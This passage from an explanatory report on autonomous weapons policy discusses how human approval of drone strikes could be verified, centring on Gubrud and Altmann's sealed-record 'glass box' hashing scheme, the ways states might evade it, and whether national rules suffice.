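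An armed force can also use other software. The Congressional Research Service says that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia ran recognition software on a small Nvidia computer, and no AI company's terms of use prevented that. A supplier's refusal matters more for weapons that would need the newest models to interpret complicated scenes or orders, especially if few other companies could replace that supplier.

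A limit on where the model runs can rely on engineering. If the model exists only on a company's servers, it cannot select targets for a drone whose link has been jammed. This restricts weapons that operate out of contact, but it does little about drones with a working link, because the model could still choose targets and send them to the drones without anyone approving them. For this reason, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is part of the weapon system, even if it runs somewhere else. Even under this limit, the model could also help engineers write and train a smaller program that fits on a drone.

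### What inspectors can see in the hardware

Other states could ask to inspect the weapons. Arms inspectors can count missiles or measure warheads, and they could easily verify a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew, since such vehicles usually have nowhere for a person to sit. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) explains that a ban on autonomous attacks is harder to check because new software or a change of setting may be enough to turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous weapon. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and they expect states to reject inspections meant to check this.

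The deeper problem is that human approval happens when the weapon is used, so inspecting the weapon beforehand can't confirm it. An inspector who found on Monday that a drone was set to wait for an operator would not know how a unit used it on Tuesday.

Hardware can sometimes show that no human approved a target. If a drone has no radio receiver or cable, nobody can have approved a target it found after launch. But the presence of a receiver does not show that anybody used it.

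### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of ICRAC, therefore propose to verify attacks instead of weapons. Their treaty would require a human decision for each use of force, with a narrow exception for supervised defences against incoming projectiles. A treaty organisation would check compliance afterwards from records that the state could not secretly change. The scheme would work as follows:

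1. The console records the attack. The record includes the video and data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. It also contains codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key without which the weapon will not work.
2. The state keeps the part of the record that covers the moments up to and including the commands to select and attack the target.
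3. A device on the console calculates a hash of that record, which is a short code derived from all the data in it. The device stores the hash with the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box detects the shot, notes when it happened and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
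5. Inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the hashes and times to the treaty organisation's database.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation asks the state for the record of that attack and compares it with the stored hash.

The hash acts as a seal, because changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash. With a modern 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered record matches by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷. A spy who broke into the database of hashes would learn nothing about the records.

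Suppose an operator selects a lorry at 14:03:05 and orders the attack at 14:03:20, and the weapon's box detects a missile launch at 14:03:22. The order came first, so it could have caused the launch. If the box had instead detected the launch at 14:03:18, the weapon would have fired before anyone ordered it to. The console's record would also show how long the operator had to look at the lorry, in this case 15 seconds, and what was on the screen during that time.

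Only the treaty organisation could demand a record under this proposal. A government or human rights group that suspected a violation would have to persuade the organisation to demand one. Gubrud and Altmann do not define how much evidence is enough. A low threshold would invite requests meant to expose an enemy's tactics, while a high one could prevent investigation of the attacks that most need it.

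### How a state could cheat

A seal proves that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the record was true to begin with. A state could have a soldier press the approval button whenever the software proposed a target, and the hashes would still match and the times would still be in the right order. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn made the same point about existing systems at a congressional hearing in September 2026, where she said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Military Times reports. Investigators could see from the records if a soldier had approved hundreds of targets after two seconds each, but they would still need a standard for how long a review should take.

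A more determined state could feed the console a staged video and let software issue the commands. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They rely on making the evidence hard to forge, with personal keys, cameras and two boxes that have to agree. Each safeguard requires more people to take part in the fraud, and their treaty would oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations.

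The state could also claim to have lost the record. The treaty organisation would know from the stored hash that a record had existed but could not reconstruct it. The proposal does not specify what should happen in that case. A treaty could make the loss of a record without a good explanation a presumed violation, although a record may really be lost when a console is destroyed in war.

The simplest way to evade inspection is to keep some weapons off the register and never fit them with a box. Inspectors would then have nothing to check unless an unregistered weapon turned up after an attack. Secrecy becomes harder as the number of attacks grows. If each strike independently had a 1% chance of leaving wreckage that revealed an illegal weapon, the chance of at least one such find in 300 strikes would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. A state that expected an inquiry would also encrypt its weapons'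 computers, which Russia had not done with the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

One-way drones make compliance hard to prove, even for an honest state. The weapon's glass box has to survive until someone can read it. That works for a reusable aircraft that fires missiles, but not for a loitering munition that blows itself up. A drone could transmit its data before impact, unless the enemy is jamming the link. For the Ukrainian drone, the console would preserve proof that an operator had marked one vehicle, but nobody could check the drone's own record to see whether it had switched to another.

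The scheme also assumes a treaty under which a human chooses every target. The ICRC would allow some autonomous attacks on military objects, so under a treaty on its terms, a missing approval would not prove a violation. A version of the scheme for such a treaty could instead seal the launch order, including its target profile, area and time limit. Investigators could then compare the order with what the weapon struck.

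### Records in recent proposals

Altmann (2024) returned to the idea in *Verification Is Possible*, after armed drones had spread to around 40 countries. He maintains that secure records can help prove that attacks by uncrewed vehicles were under human control. As more countries acquire such weapons, inspectors also have more consoles, boxes and bases to visit.

The 2026 proposals also include record-keeping, but mostly leave the records with the state that made the attack. The July draft in Geneva included a traceability requirement, which states later removed. The Senate's draft would require the Pentagon to keep records of how weapons select targets. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and military ethicist, urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how complex statistical software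 reached a recommendation.

Records of this kind could help a commander find faults and a court assign blame. They would not convince a rival government, because the state that keeps them could edit or withhold them. Adding Gubrud and Altmann's seal would take fairly little extra work. If the Pentagon already had to store the selection data for every attack, it could deposit a hash of the data with an outside body without revealing the data itself. Even without a treaty, the hash would later show whether the file was the original.

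The problem Chapa warns about also limits what any record can establish. A complete file may contain the image the drone saw, the software version and the result "military lorry", and still not explain why the software classified a delivery van that way. This matters little for establishing who approved the attack, but a great deal for deciding whether that person could have noticed the mistake.

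### Are national rules enough?

States have their own reasons to control these weapons, since an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who launch it. After a Patriot shot down an American F-18 in 2003, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, and it did so without waiting for a treaty or an inspector. A military hierarchy can also punish violations and revise its rules every year, while the Geneva talks have taken more than a decade to produce a non-binding text. Horowitz said in 2022 that the American directive had set a strong foundation, though he was responsible for that policy.

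International practice gives this view some support. Gubrud and Altmann list several agreements that states regularly respect even though they contain no means of checking compliance, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies could easily do without those weapons, and each side needs more trust in the other's compliance when a banned weapon would be more useful for winning.

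The June memorandum shows how that distrust affects national policy. In it, the White House complains that rivals use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and that earlier administrations slowed its adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum still requires testing and systems that people can control. But a government that believes its rivals have no safeguards will find each delay harder to justify. The Pentagon now plans a separate command for autonomous warfare that should begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission statement, which is about building uncrewed weapons rapidly, cheaply and in large numbers.

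So far, the clearest signs of erosion are in the offices that check compliance. The Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds, according to Liang, although the Senate's draft would give that office the job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. Military Times reports that an inspector general's review from May 2026 examined the department's programme for reducing civilian harm and found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a data platform had ended and a senior committee had stopped meeting. The department can lose the people who would notice a breach even while a directive stays in force unchanged. None of this proves that competition with other countries caused the erosion, since budgets and political priorities change for many reasons.

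Human Rights Watch accepted in 2023 that the American directive showed a serious commitment to having policies and processes, but considered it an inadequate response to the risks. The American experience since then supports that criticism more than the praise. The Senate's draft, however, moves toward stronger rules and had support from both parties in committee, so competition does not always weaken rules.

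In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should deter cheating, because the military benefits are "uncertain and hypothetical". On this reasoning, a state has an incentive to comply only if pL is greater than G, where G is what it gains from breaking the rules, p is the probability that others find out, and L is what it then loses. Sealed records and inspections raise p. The war in Ukraine has raised G, because a drone that can attack without a communications link is useful against an enemy that jams those links. L may seem small to a government already under sanctions or losing a war.

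Outside checks could still help states that would prefer to comply but doubt that their rivals will. To accept inspectors, these states would have to give up some secrecy. The sealed-record scheme would not require them to share source code or training data, which Turkey refuses to do, since only the glass boxes have to be open. But it would put foreign inspectors in their drone bases and give them the time of every strike.
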